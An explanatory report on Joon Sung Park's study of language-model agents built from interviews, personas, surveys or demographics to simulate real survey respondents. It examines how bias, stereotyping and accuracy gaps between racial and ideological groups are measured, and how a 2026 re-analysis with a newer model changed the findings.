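# Interview-based and demographic AI agents: what Joon Sung Park's study found about bias

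## How language models are made to stand in for people, and how bias is measured

Social scientists have begun to ask language models survey questions instead of asking people. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Given a description of a voter, it can answer questions as that voter might. Researchers are drawn to this mostly because it is cheap and fast, and it lets them test a questionnaire or a policy message before paying human participants. The worry is that the model will give answers based on stereotypes of the voter's race, sex or party.

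Joon Sung Park, a computer scientist at Stanford University, became known for *Generative Agents* (2023), for which he and colleagues created a simulated town of 25 characters run by a language model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likens the town's inhabitants to characters in the video game The Sims. Park's team later interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They tested whether a model given a person's interview could predict that person's answers to surveys and experiments. They also tested whether its accuracy was more even across racial and political groups than that of a model given only demographic facts. The paper came out in November 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. In autumn 2026 Park, Zou and colleagues rewrote it as *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Between the two versions,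 Park and two coauthors founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour.

### From a description to an answer

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) established the approach of prompting a language model with demographics. The study used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Such a model assigns a probability to every possible next word based on the words so far, picks one of the likelier words, adds it to the text and repeats. For example, "home" is a more likely next word than "bananas" after "Can you come", but less likely after "Can you eat".

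Argyle and colleagues used this by starting the prompt with a first-person backstory, built from details a real survey participant had reported, such as race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics and churchgoing. To predict a vote, they ended the backstory with an unfinished sentence about whom the speaker voted for that year, and recorded the probability GPT-3 assigned to each candidate's name. If the Republican got more than half, they counted a Republican vote.

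The researchers used the model only to estimate P(V | B), the chance of vote V given backstory B. They took the mix of backstories, P(B), from the American National Election Studies, a nationally representative survey, because the model's own mix would reflect people who write on the internet, who are a poor sample of the electorate. Adding up P(V | B) × P(B) over all the backstories gives an estimate of the national vote. They named the method silicon sampling.

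The method worked rather well for its time. GPT-3 put Mitt Romney's share of the 2012 vote at 39.1 percent, against 40.4 percent among the human respondents, though it overstated Donald Trump's 2020 share by six points. The simulated vote matched the individual respondent's reported vote in 85 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the year. Agreement was 97 percent for strong partisans, but only 53 to 62 percent for independents who leaned to neither party, which is not much better than a coin toss. The prompt did best where the label nearly determined the answer. Argyle and colleagues claimed to reproduce the spread of answers within a group, and said that the method did not simulate specific individuals.

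Park's study simulates individual people. This report uses "agent" to mean a language model prompted to answer as one real person (the 2026 version of the paper uses "simulation"). The agents differ in what information the model receives about that person.

A demographic agent receives only five attributes of the person it represents, in a format close to that of Argyle and colleagues. Park and colleagues' example begins "Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative" and then states that the speaker is a strong Republican, white, male and 50 years old.

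A persona agent gets a short paragraph in which a participant describes themselves as they might to a stranger. One comes from a 20-year-old New Yorker of "working middle class" background who likes sports, nature and trying new restaurants, and who lives with both parents and a younger sister. It is much more personal than five labels, but it doesn't mention abortion, taxes or the courts.

An interview agent gets the transcript of a participant's two-hour interview, which contains about 6,500 words of the participant's speech on average. A voice program conducted the interviews. It followed a script from the American Voices Project, a large interview study of American life, and generated follow-up questions as it went. The script starts with the person's life story and later covers public issues, including how the person has been thinking about race. In the 2024 version, the model also received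 its own notes on the transcript, which it had generated in the role of an expert.

A survey agent gets the person's answers to survey questions other than the one it has to predict, and a combined agent gets both those answers and the interview. In the 2026 version, all five kinds of agent are told to answer as the person would and to choose from the listed options. The instructions are the same, so any difference in accuracy should come from the material each agent is given.

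### Why demographic prompts drew suspicion

Two people who share the same five attributes produce the same prompt, so any difference between their simulated answers is due to chance, and the simulation misses whatever they actually disagree about. The model can only add what it associates with those attributes. Argyle and colleagues considered these associations useful because, they argued, GPT-3 has many biases that each match a real group, rather than the single bias critics had described. But even an association that is accurate for a group on average is wrong about many of its members, and some associations may not be accurate on average. When the goal is to predict real people, stereotyping means giving the answer expected of a person's group when that person would answer differently.

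Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, tried to measure something close to this, which they called caricature. A caricature has to be recognisable as its subject (individuation) and has to overdo the features that make it so (exaggeration). Take a nonbinary person writing about computers. The researchers had GPT-4 generate 100 forum posts by that persona on that topic, and further posts by an unspecified "person" on the same topic and by the persona with no topic at all. They first trained a classifier to tell the persona's posts from the plain person's. If it could do no better than chance, there was no caricature to look for. Next they found the words that set the persona-only posts apart from the topic-only posts, and used numerical representations of those words to construct an axis running from topic to persona. The score is a position along it:

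exaggeration = (s − t) / (p − t)

Here s, t and p are the average similarities between the axis and the posts under test, the topic-only posts and the persona-only posts, respectively. The score is 0 when the posts under test read like anyone's posts about computers, and 1 when they read like text about being nonbinary that doesn't mention computers.

GPT-4's posts in this example dwelt on identity. Across 15 personas, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative ones had the highest exaggeration scores in the forum setting. Posts on broad, uncontroversial topics such as health were more caricatured than posts on narrow ones. This is mildly reassuring for survey research, where questions tend to be specific.

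Cheng and colleagues note that the measure can miss stereotypes. The "woman" persona scored low, yet with no topic set, the model wrote a delighted review of a new vacuum cleaner in that persona. A larger limitation is that the model wrote every text in the comparison. A high score means that the persona's identity has displaced the topic, but it doesn't show how real nonbinary people would have written about computers.

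Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared models' answers with those of real people in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They distinguish two faults. A model misportrays a group when its answers resemble what outsiders think of the group more than what members say for themselves. It flattens a group when its answers vary less than the members' own.

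The researchers trace the first fault to the training text. Online writing seldom states the author's identity. When a phrase like "a blind person" appears, the writer may not be blind, so a prompt containing the phrase leads the model to draw on writing about the group. To test this, the researchers recruited 3,200 participants across 16 identities and collected answers both from members of each group and from outsiders imitating them. They then compared the answers of four models with both sets to see which they resembled more. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border, which sounds much like a sighted person's guess.

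The results varied by group and by question. Wang and colleagues made 24 comparisons for each persona on questions about what it is like to live with a given identity (six measures of similarity on each of the four models). The answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' version in 23 of the 24 comparisons for a White person, 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. Black and Asian personas did not stand out. The effect did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive.

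Wang and colleagues explain flattening by saying that training rewards a model for producing the likelier text, which discourages a wide range of answers. This explanation seems incomplete. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, scores best when the model's probabilities match the real spread of answers, including rare ones, so something else must narrow them. Later tuning is a plausible cause, since Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which certain models tuned to follow instructions tended to give the most common response. Whatever the cause, Wang and colleagues did find flattening in their tests. They also object to identity prompts on principle, because such prompts treat identity as the thing that makes people differ.

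In survey prediction, misportrayal would shift a whole group's predicted answers in the wrong direction, while flattening can leave the group's average intact but still get its less typical members wrong.

The models in these studies are now old. Wang and colleagues ran their models in the summer of 2023, and GPT-3 is older still. But the general concern remains. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that samples from GPT 5.4 still "diverge meaningfully" from the human samples they should match.

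### The accuracy gap

Park's study instead treated bias as a difference in accuracy between groups. *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a 2025 Stanford HAI policy brief by the research team, called the interview agents "less biased than previously used simulation tools".

The main test is the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey of attitudes, behaviour and background. An agent's accuracy is the share of questions on which it picks the same option as the person it represents. Close answers don't count, so if someone calls sex before marriage "almost always wrong" and the agent picks "always wrong", the agent gets no credit. The accuracy gap is the average accuracy across people in the best-predicted group minus the average in the worst-predicted group. If the averages for three groups are 70, 66 and 61 percent, the gap is 70 − 61 = 9 percentage points.

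Park and colleagues call this the Demographic Parity Difference. The name can mislead because machine learning fairness researchers more often use it for differences between groups in how frequently a system makes a favourable decision, such as approving a loan.

The middle group's score in the example doesn't affect the gap, which would be 9 points whether that group scored 62 or 69. Overall accuracy doesn't affect it either, so agents that were only 50 percent accurate for every group would have a gap of zero. The gap also doesn't measure stereotyping, because it counts all wrong answers, whichever way they lean.

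Because the gap compares only the highest- and lowest-scoring groups, it is also sensitive to chance, especially when some groups are small. In Park's sample, 833 participants identified as white and 53 as Asian (they could choose more than one category). If accuracy varied from person to person with a standard deviation of 8 points, the average would be uncertain by about 0.3 points for the 833 people and 1.1 points for the 53. Small groups will therefore rank highest or lowest more often than their true accuracy warrants. These errors don't cancel out, because the gap can't fall below zero. Three groups of 53 people whom the agents predict equally well would still show a gap of nearly 2 points on average, and adding more groups of that size would widen it, so a gap of a few points means little without a margin of error.

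### Retest consistency and normalized accuracy

People do not always agree with themselves. Some change their minds, and some had no firm view to begin with or misread the question. Park's team had all 1,052 participants take the surveys and experiments again about two weeks later. The share of questions on which a person gives the same answer both times is that person's retest consistency, and dividing by it gives the normalized accuracy:

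normalized accuracy = agent accuracy / retest consistency

If a participant repeats 80 percent of their answers when retested, and an agent matches 68 percent of the participant's answers, the agent scores 68 / 80 = 0.85. Stanford HAI's statement that the interview agents were 85 percent as accurate as the participants themselves refers to this kind of ratio, and the raw accuracy was lower. The 2026 version reports raw accuracy next to retest consistency in the main text and moves the ratio to the supplement.

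Normalized accuracy can exceed 1.0. If a person picks the same one of two options nine times in ten, two separate answers from that person agree 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An agent that always picks the favoured option is right 90 percent of the time, so its normalized accuracy is about 1.10 (0.90 ÷ 0.82).

Normalizing can also change the apparent accuracy gap between groups. Suppose agents predict one group's answers with 70 percent accuracy and another's with 63 percent, a gap of 7 points. If the first group repeats 80 percent of its own answers when asked again and the second repeats 72 percent, both have a normalized accuracy of 0.875 and the gap disappears. The agents are still wrong more often about the second group, but that group's answers are less consistent and so harder for anyone to predict.

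## The 2026 re-analysis of the same people with a newer model

The 2024 version reported smaller accuracy gaps between racial groups and between ideological groups for interview agents than for demographic agents. Park and colleagues have now tested this again with the same 1,052 interview transcripts and both rounds of survey answers, all from the summer of 2024. Any difference in the results therefore comes from the agents, the choice of questions or the scoring.

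### What the researchers changed

The biggest change is the model. The 2024 agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, released that year, and the 2026 agents run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The prompt is also much simpler. It leaves out the expert notes and no longer requires the model to reason through every answer option before choosing.

Survey agents and combined agents are now main conditions. A survey agent has the person's answers to questions closely related to the one it is predicting. When predicting someone's view of sex before marriage, for example, it has their answer about sex between young teenagers. In a GPT-4o test on 100 participants, accuracy fell from 64.3 to 60.2 percent when the researchers withheld the whole block of related questions.

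The researchers also cut the GSS test from 177 questions to 150, because some of its questions nearly duplicated ones in the interview. Both asked, for instance, whether the person was born in the United States, so an interview agent could copy the answer from the transcript. To find the duplicates, the researchers had GPT-4.1 compare all 54,694 pairs of GSS and interview questions. It flagged 24 GSS questions, and people checking its work found three more. The 27 include questions about marital status, religion, parents' schooling, party, race and sex. Interview agents score 72.4 percent on all 177 questions and 69.4 percent on the remaining 150, so the overlap had raised their score by about three points.

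Earlier versions of the paper also misdescribed the prompt for the demographic agents. They said it listed five attributes, but the reported accuracy came from a prompt that contained answers to about 18 background questions and left out ideology, party and age. GPT-4o scores 56.2 percent with the five-attribute prompt, compared with 57.9 percent with the other. All the demographic results below use the five-attribute prompt.

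The re-analysis adds 95 percent confidence intervals for the gaps. To compute them, the researchers resampled the 1,052 participants with replacement 10,000 times and recalculated each gap every time. They also shuffled the group labels 2,000 times to see how large a gap chance alone would produce.

### Accuracy

Demographic agents matched 60.4 percent of participants' GSS answers and persona agents matched 59.7 percent. Always picking the sample's most common answer would have matched 59.3 percent. Even with a much stronger model, then, five demographic labels or a short self-description help very little in predicting how a particular person will answer. Interview agents matched 69.4 percent, survey agents 69.3 percent and combined agents 72.8 percent. When participants retook the survey, they matched 79.5 percent of their own earlier answers.

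Interview and survey agents nearly tied overall, but they did better on different topics. Interview agents were more accurate on facts and behaviour (80 percent against 76), while survey agents were more accurate on political attitudes (69 against 67) and on social and moral ones (68 against 65). The near-tie also depends on which answers count as correct, because interview agents lead by 0.85 points when scored against the answers participants gave two weeks later. Survey agents probably have an advantage on the original answers because they are given other answers from the same sitting, which were affected by the same mood or misreadings.

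Much of the interview seems unnecessary. When the researchers removed a random 80 percent of each transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1 percent.

On the Big Five, a questionnaire that scores five personality traits, the average correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.73 for demographic agents, 0.83 for interview agents and 0.86 for combined agents. But in five economic games played for real money, such as one that involved dividing $5 with another participant, the interview and combined agents had no less error than the demographic agents.

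The 1,052 participants were also somewhat easier to predict than the people who dropped out. The researchers built agents for 415 people who had finished the interview but had no recorded second round. Both demographic and combined agents were about 4 points less accurate for these dropouts, who were more likely to be Republican and to have low incomes. Combined agents outperformed demographic agents by nearly the same margin in both groups, 11.8 points for the dropouts and 12.4 for the participants.

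### Gaps by ideology and race

The table compares the two models on the same people and the same 150 questions, using the gaps reported in the supplement. Accuracy is in percent and gaps are in percentage points.

| | Accuracy, GPT-4o | Accuracy, Opus 5.5 | Ideology gap, GPT-4o | Ideology gap, Opus 5.5 | Race gap, GPT-4o | Race gap, Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic agents | 56.2 | 60.4 | 14.0 | 7.9 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
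| Persona agents | 56.2 | 59.7 | 13.0 | 10.3 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Interview agents | 65.6 | 69.4 | 8.6 | 6.9 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Survey agents | 64.9 | 69.3 | 6.3 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Combined agents | 68.3 | 72.8 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

For comparison, participants' retest consistency was 79.5 percent, with a gap of 5.2 points by ideology and 3.7 by race.

With Opus 5.5, the ideology gap is 1.0 point smaller for interview agents than for demographic agents, but the interval runs from 2.2 points smaller to 0.4 points larger, so there may be no difference. Survey answers do narrow the gap, which is 3.4 points smaller for survey agents than for demographic agents (interval 1.9 to 5.0) and 2.7 points smaller for combined agents (1.1 to 4.2). Combined agents also have a significantly smaller gap than interview agents, which suggests that the survey answers account for most of the reduction.

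The 2024 result for race has reversed. The accuracy gap between racial groups (white, Black and other) is 1.8 points larger for interview agents than for demographic agents (interval 0.8 to 2.9). No other kind of agent differs significantly from the demographic agents on this gap. Across all three groups, race accounts for 0.8 percent of the person-to-person variation in accuracy for demographic agents and 3.5 percent for interview agents, so the reversal doesn't depend on the choice of measure.

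Interviews still improved predictions for every racial group, by at least 3.5 points, though some groups gained more than others. A group's accuracy can't differ from the overall average by more than the gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups. The worst-predicted group therefore scores at least 65.8 percent with interview agents (69.4 − 3.6), while the best-predicted group scores at most 62.2 percent with demographic agents (60.4 + 1.8).

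The main 2024 claim that interview agents are more accurate than demographic agents holds up well, as they still lead by 9 points. The claim that they are more evenly accurate across ideological groups is now uncertain for agents built from interviews alone, but it holds when survey answers are added. The claim that they are more evenly accurate across racial groups does not hold with the new model. The abstract of the 2026 version no longer mentions gaps between groups.

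### Other groups and other tests

Gender gaps on the GSS are at most 0.8 points for every kind of agent.

The accuracy gap between education groups falls from 6.9 points for demographic agents to 4.0 for interview agents, 2.7 for combined agents and 1.7 for survey agents. All three reductions are significant. This is the best evidence in the new results that interviews can even out accuracy, but it rests on few people, because the worst-predicted group is always those who didn't finish high school, and there are only about 24 of them.

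The gap between income groups falls from 3.7 points to 2.2–2.7 points. I would be wary of this result because the income data look inconsistent. In the grouping used for it, 48 percent of participants have incomes under $25,000 a year, compared with 19 percent in the records of the firm that recruited them.

The gap by religious attendance is larger for agents built from richer material. It is 4.8 points for interview agents and 3.9 for combined agents, compared with 2.7 for demographic agents. The researchers give no intervals for these figures.

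On the Big Five and the economic games, most gaps were no larger than those produced by shuffling the labels. Across ideology, race and gender, the only gap that differed significantly from the demographic agents' gap was the survey agents' race gap on the Big Five, which was smaller.

### The new model or the dropped questions?

The dropped questions can't explain the reversal by race. On the same 150 questions, GPT-4o interview and demographic agents are both most accurate for white participants and least accurate for Black participants. As in the 2024 version, the race gap is smaller for interview agents (2.2 points) than for demographic agents (3.4). The order reverses only when Opus 5.5 and its simpler prompt replace GPT-4o and the old prompt. The supplement doesn't include Opus 5.5's gaps on all 177 questions, so it is unknown how much dropping questions changed the size of those gaps.

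The model's effect on the gaps is hard to separate from the prompt's because the researchers don't report gaps for GPT-4o with the new prompt or for Opus 5.5 with the old one. They did compare accuracy on 64 participants, where Opus 5.5 interview agents scored 72.3 percent with the old step-by-step instructions and 72.4 percent with the new ones. This makes the model the more likely cause, but two prompts with the same average accuracy could still produce different gaps.

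The original race result may also have been weaker than it looked. GPT-4o's gaps have no intervals, but the interval for the Opus 5.5 race comparison extends about 1.1 points either side of the estimate. If the GPT-4o comparison is about as uncertain, its 1.2-point advantage for interviews is barely distinguishable from zero. GPT-4o's 5.4-point advantage for interviews by ideology is much too large to be explained by that uncertainty. It shrank with Opus 5.5 mainly because the demographic agents improved. Given five labels, Opus 5.5 agents had an ideology gap of 7.9 points, smaller than the 8.6 points for GPT-4o agents given a full interview.

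The study's preregistration, the analysis plan that the researchers filed as data collection began, included tests of whether accuracy varies with each of ten demographic variables, but not the gap comparisons. After a correction for the number of tests, GSS accuracy for GPT-4o interview agents varied with ideology, party, age, sexual orientation and education. For Opus 5.5 interview agents, it varied with the first four and ethnicity, but not education. The ethnicity result fits the wider race gap, although these tests don't compare interview agents with demographic ones.

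Other research also suggests that a result from one model may not carry over to the next. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of small design choices in simulations of a social media echo chamber and the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which players choose whether to cooperate. In the game, they presented the characters' descriptions in a plain, descriptive or tabular format. They ran each condition 30 times on GPT-5.2 and checked the results on three other models. The effect of these choices varied substantially between models. The characters were not matched to real people, so the study can't explain the race result, but it is a good reason to test more than one model.

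Park's team tested more models, but only for accuracy. *Are Large Language Models Chameleons?* (2024) had found that more advanced models did not necessarily match real survey data more closely, but newer models have so far made interview agents more accurate. With the same prompt, accuracy on 50 participants was 5 points higher with GPT-6.1 Sol than with GPT-4o, and Opus 5.5 did as well as GPT-6.1 Sol. A sample of 50 would contain only about seven Black participants, far too few to measure a race gap. It is still unknown whether the reversal is particular to Opus 5.5.

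### How small should a gap be?

Participants' retest consistency varies by 5.2 points across ideological groups and by 3.7 points across racial groups. Since less consistent people are harder to predict, some gap in accuracy between groups would remain even if the agents had equally good information about everyone.

By this benchmark, several of the gaps look unremarkable. The combined agents' ideology gap equals the gap in participants' own consistency, and the interview agents' race gap is almost the same as the participants'. Interview and combined agents are also least accurate about moderates, who are the least consistent over two weeks. The researchers don't say whether the racial group the agents predict least accurately is also the least consistent. If it isn't, the similar race gaps are a coincidence and inconsistency can't explain the agents' gap.

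Even when the groups do match, the retest gap is only a rough guide to the best possible agent's gap. In the earlier example, a person picks the same one of two options nine times in ten, so their retest consistency is 82 percent and the best possible agent predicts their answers with 90 percent accuracy. For someone who picks the favoured option 87 percent of the time, the figures are 77.4 and 87 percent. Between groups made up of these two kinds of people, the retest gap is 4.6 points, but the best agent's gap is only 3. The retest gap is larger because a person's inconsistency affects both of the answers being compared, whereas the agent is scored against only one. An agent whose gap equals the retest gap may therefore still have room to improve.

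A gap well below the benchmark isn't necessarily a good sign either, because agents with little information about anyone can be about equally wrong about everyone. The demographic agents' race gap is 1.8 points, half the participants' own and within the range that shuffled labels produce, but these agents are barely more accurate than guessing the sample's most common answer. Better information can widen the gap by improving predictions most for people whose answers are stable.

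### The authors' interests

Park founded Simile with his coauthors Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, and a fourth author, Robb Willer, holds equity in it. A fifth, Jonne Kamphorst, cofounded Prior Foundry, which also runs AI simulations of populations. Park and colleagues state that they designed the study, collected the data and ran the initial analyses before either company existed, and made the revisions afterwards. Both companies would benefit if people believed simulations were accurate. The race result does little to encourage that belief, and the authors report it in the main text.

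Stanford holds the data, and the participants' consent allows only academic use. Researchers can apply for the agents' answers and each participant's scores, which should be enough to recalculate the gaps. The team has not publicly released the interviews, so outsiders can't readily run them through another model to see whether the race result changes again.

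## Whether interviews make agents stereotype less

In Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025), Park said that an interview includes a person's idiosyncrasies, so models "don't resort to making race-based generalizations as often". It is plausible that interviews might reduce bias this way, since a two-hour conversation gives a model much more information about a person than five labels do.

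Park's team had measured bias by the accuracy gap, which can't test this explanation. Suppose 60 percent of group A would answer yes to a question and 60 percent of group B would answer no. An agent that answers yes for every member of A and no for every member of B is right about 60 percent of the people in each group. The accuracy gap is zero, even though the agent gives everyone their group's majority answer, including those who disagree with it. The agent also widens the difference between the groups from 20 points (60 percent yes against 40) to 100.

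The gap can also widen while stereotyping falls. If interviews let the agent identify half of the dissenters in group A but none in group B, its accuracy rises to 80 percent for A and stays at 60 percent for B. The agent now stereotypes fewer people, but the gap is 20 points. So the wider race gap of the Opus 5.5 interview agents doesn't refute Park's explanation, and the narrower GPT-4o gap didn't confirm it. Testing the explanation requires checking which wrong answers the agents give.

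### Following the person or the group

The 2026 version includes such a test, based on one in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). Park and colleagues compared each agent's answers with the person's own answers and with those of that person's demographic agent, which represent the stereotype. An agent leans towards the stereotype if its answers match the demographic agent's more often than the person's.

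Persona agents leaned heavily towards the stereotype, matching the demographic prediction more often than they matched the person, by 15.6 points (interval 13.4 to 17.7). Agents given only the interview still leaned slightly towards it, matching the demographic prediction on 72 percent of questions and the person on 69 percent (interval for the difference 0.1 to 5.5 points). Combined agents matched the person more often, by 3.6 points (1.1 to 6.1).

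These differences look small partly because the person and the demographic prediction agree on about 60 percent of questions, where there is nothing to tell apart. The published figures allow a rough calculation for the other 40 percent:

- Interview agents depart from the demographic prediction on 28 percent of all questions, and 59 percent of those departures match the person. That makes 16.5 percent of all questions.
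- Their other correct answers, about 53 percent of all questions (69.4 − 16.5), also match the demographic prediction.
- They match the demographic prediction on 72 percent of questions in total, so on about 19 percent (72 − 53) they follow it and are wrong.

When a person's answer differs from the demographic prediction, an interview agent gives the stereotyped answer about 48 percent of the time and the person's answer about 42 percent. By the same calculation, combined agents give the stereotyped answer about 40 percent of the time and the person's answer about 50 percent, while the figures for persona agents are 63 and 25 percent. A demographic agent gives the stereotyped answer every time, by definition, so an interview removes about half of the stereotyping.

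Some of what remains may be noise in the participants' answers. When Park and colleagues counted only answers that people gave both times they were asked, interview agents matched the person more often than the demographic prediction by 1.5 points, and combined agents by 7.6 points.

The demographic prediction is also an imperfect stand-in for a stereotype, because much of it doesn't depend on the person's group. The researchers ran Opus 5.5 for 200 participants with no information about the person. This generic agent gave the same answer all 200 times on 83 percent of questions. Demographic agents matched the generic agent 75 percent of the time and the person 61 percent of the time. Combined agents matched the generic agent 64 percent of the time and the person 73 percent of the time. So when an interview agent gives the "stereotyped" answer, it may be giving the model's default answer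 for anyone rather than a generalization about race or party.

The test also doesn't isolate race, because the demographic prediction combines it with ideology, party, gender and age. Park's claim was about race in particular, and that part remains untested. Researchers could test it by changing only the person's race in the material given to each agent and counting how many answers change.

### Attitudes that fit the label too well

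Agents can also stereotype people by making their views fit their ideology too closely. Real people don't always hold the views their ideology suggests. For example, a conservative may favour legal abortion, or a liberal may oppose gun permits. Across 92 political and social questions, the average correlation (ignoring sign) between participants' answers and their ideology was 0.26, compared with 0.57 for demographic agents, 0.43 for interview agents and 0.38 for combined agents. Park and colleagues credit this measure to Barrie and Cerina's *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (2026). They also cite that paper for the finding that demographic agents' answers vary along too few underlying dimensions.

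The table shows the three measures. In the first two columns, a positive number means the agent matched the demographic or generic prediction more often than it matched the person.

| | Lean towards demographic prediction (points) | Lean towards generic agent (points) | Correlation of attitudes with ideology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic agents | – | +14 | 0.57 |
| Persona agents | +16 | +20 | 0.33 |
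| Interview agents | +3 | −4 | 0.43 |
| Survey agents | +2 | −3 | 0.43 |
| Combined agents | −4 | −10 | 0.38 |
| Participants | −19 | −23 | 0.26 |

Park and colleagues attribute the persona agents' 0.33 to noise, which weakens every correlation, and persona agents are the least accurate of the five. The low figure therefore doesn't show that they stereotype less.

Noise also explains part of the difference between agents and people. Interview agents give the same answer 96 percent of the time when the researchers run them twice, whereas participants repeat only 80 percent of their answers after two weeks. More consistent answers produce stronger correlations even without bias. Correlations between pairs of questions are 2.0 times as strong for interview agents as for participants. Correcting for noise in both groups reduces this to 1.4 times, and the remaining excess is harder to explain.

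Unlike the race gap, this result holds for both models. On the ideology measure, combined agents closed 60 percent of the distance between demographic agents and people with both GPT-4o and Opus 5.5. Flattening, the loss of variety that Wang and colleagues described, depends much more on the model. With Opus 5.5, the spread of answers was 70 percent of the participants' spread for demographic agents and 84 percent for interview agents. With GPT-4o, the figures were 94 and 93 percent, respectively, so there was almost no flattening for interviews to reduce.

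### What an interview contains

If Park is right, interviews help because the model can use facts about the person instead of generalizations. To measure how often the interviews contain those facts, the researchers had Opus 5.5 read 200 transcripts and label whether each one stated or implied the person's answer to each GSS question. The transcripts stated the answer to 10.5 percent of questions and stated or implied it for 41.4 percent.

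Park and colleagues describe two processes, retrieval and inference. In retrieval, the model finds an answer the person gave while discussing something else. For example, a participant asked about health might say they are too ill to work, which also answers a question about employment. In inference, the model works out an answer the person did not state, such as that someone enrolled in school probably has no supervisor at work.

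Both processes work much better for some topics than others. In the transcripts, people stated or implied the answers to 70 percent of questions about facts and behaviour, and 72 percent of questions about their own health, happiness, class or religious identity. They did so for only 26 percent of questions about political attitudes and votes, and 24 percent of those about social and moral attitudes. They stated the answer outright for just 2 percent of the political questions and 1 percent of the social and moral ones.

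The accuracy gains follow the same pattern. Interview agents beat demographic agents by 15 points on facts and behaviour and by 21 on self-descriptions, but by only 5 on political attitudes and votes and 4 on social and moral attitudes. Questions about facts, behaviour and self-descriptions make up 53 of the 150 questions and account for about two thirds of the interview agents' overall lead. Yet worries about stereotyping are mostly about attitudes, such as a model assuming someone's view of the police from their race, rather than facts such as whether they had a supervisor. The stereotyping test pools all 150 questions, so the improvement on attitudes may be smaller than its results suggest.

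An inference can also be a stereotype. In one case that Opus 5.5 labelled as implied, the question was about the death penalty and the evidence was the participant's remark about being "very liberal or progressive, almost in all situations". The guess is reasonable, but a demographic agent would make the same one from the label "liberal". Interviews contain many such labels, since the script includes direct questions about race, religion and party. The party that interview agents infer correlates 0.96 with the party participants report, which is as high as participants' own consistency over two weeks. The interview gives the model other evidence to use, but the model can still rely on the person's group.

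Retrieval and inference don't explain the whole gain. Interview agents were still 5 points more accurate than demographic agents on questions whose answers the transcript neither stated nor clearly implied, and the researchers don't know why. Speech style seems to contribute little. When the researchers replaced each transcript with a bulleted summary, which removes most of the person's manner of speaking, the interview agents kept 91 percent of their lead over demographic agents.

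### Studies that gave agents other information

Few outside studies have used interviews. The closest large test is by Peng and colleagues, who built "digital twins" from people's answers to more than 500 questions. These are survey agents, but they draw on quite different material from Park's, including 279 personality questions, 85 questions testing cognitive abilities, 14 demographic questions, economic preferences and experiments on common errors of judgement. The researchers then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

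The accuracy score gives partial credit. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 is off by one sixth of the range and scores 0.833. Random answers scored 0.629 on average, a model with no information about the person 0.734, a model with only the person's demographics 0.746, and the full twins 0.748. The last two scores don't differ significantly, so adding hundreds of the person's answers to the demographics made almost no difference to accuracy.

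Peng and colleagues take this equal accuracy as initial evidence that the twins rely mostly on demographic stereotypes. It doesn't prove that, since two agents can be equally accurate and wrong about different people. The correlation between twins' and people's answers to the same question was also somewhat higher with the full information (0.20 against 0.15), so the twins did capture some individual differences. But the researchers also found more direct evidence of stereotyping, because the twins' answers were closer to those of demographics-only twins than to those of the people themselves. They also found that accuracy varied across groups, which they call representation bias.

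Extra answers helped Park's survey agents by 9 points but hardly helped Peng's twins, probably because Park's material was more closely related to the questions. Park's survey agents predicted GSS answers from other GSS answers, often on the same topic, while Peng's twins had to predict reactions to new situations from personality tests and puzzles. Park's economic games fit this explanation. Interviews didn't improve accuracy there, and the transcripts offered a basis for inferring only 5.5 percent of the choices. Personal detail seems to replace the model's default answer only when it is relevant to the question.

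Peng and colleagues also point out that it is easier to score well on Park's correlations than on theirs. For the Big Five, Park's team correlated each person's five trait scores with the agent's five, so an agent that gives everyone a typical profile can do well. Demographic agents reach 0.73 this way. It is harder for an agent to tell which people score higher on a given trait. On that measure, reported in the 2026 supplement, interview agents average 0.56, compared with 0.86 when participants retook the test. In the economic games, they average 0.11. Interview agents do distinguish between individuals, but how well they do so varies greatly with the task.

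The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, says that AI estimates in many studies stereotype groups, understate disagreement and represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones. Pew also ran its own test, using digital twins whose profiles were lists of variables. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and made especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that the twins exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal, a less extreme version of the pattern in the example of groups A and B.

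Park's interview agents exaggerate differences between groups, though less than demographic agents do. The researchers also ran five experiments on both the participants and the agents, and made 30 comparisons to check whether the effects differed between groups, such as men and women or white and non-white participants. Among the human participants, only 2 comparisons showed a statistically reliable difference, about as many as chance would produce. Demographic agents showed 12, none of which appeared among the participants. Interview agents showed 10, of which 8 did not appear among the participants. The typical difference was 5.5 times as large as the participants' for demographic agents and 2.3 times as large for interview agents. The human sample may be too small to detect some real differences, but this is unlikely to account for all the extra differences the agents showed. If interview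 agents are used to study how a policy would affect different groups, some of the differences they show will probably not exist among real people.

### Whether agents should replace people

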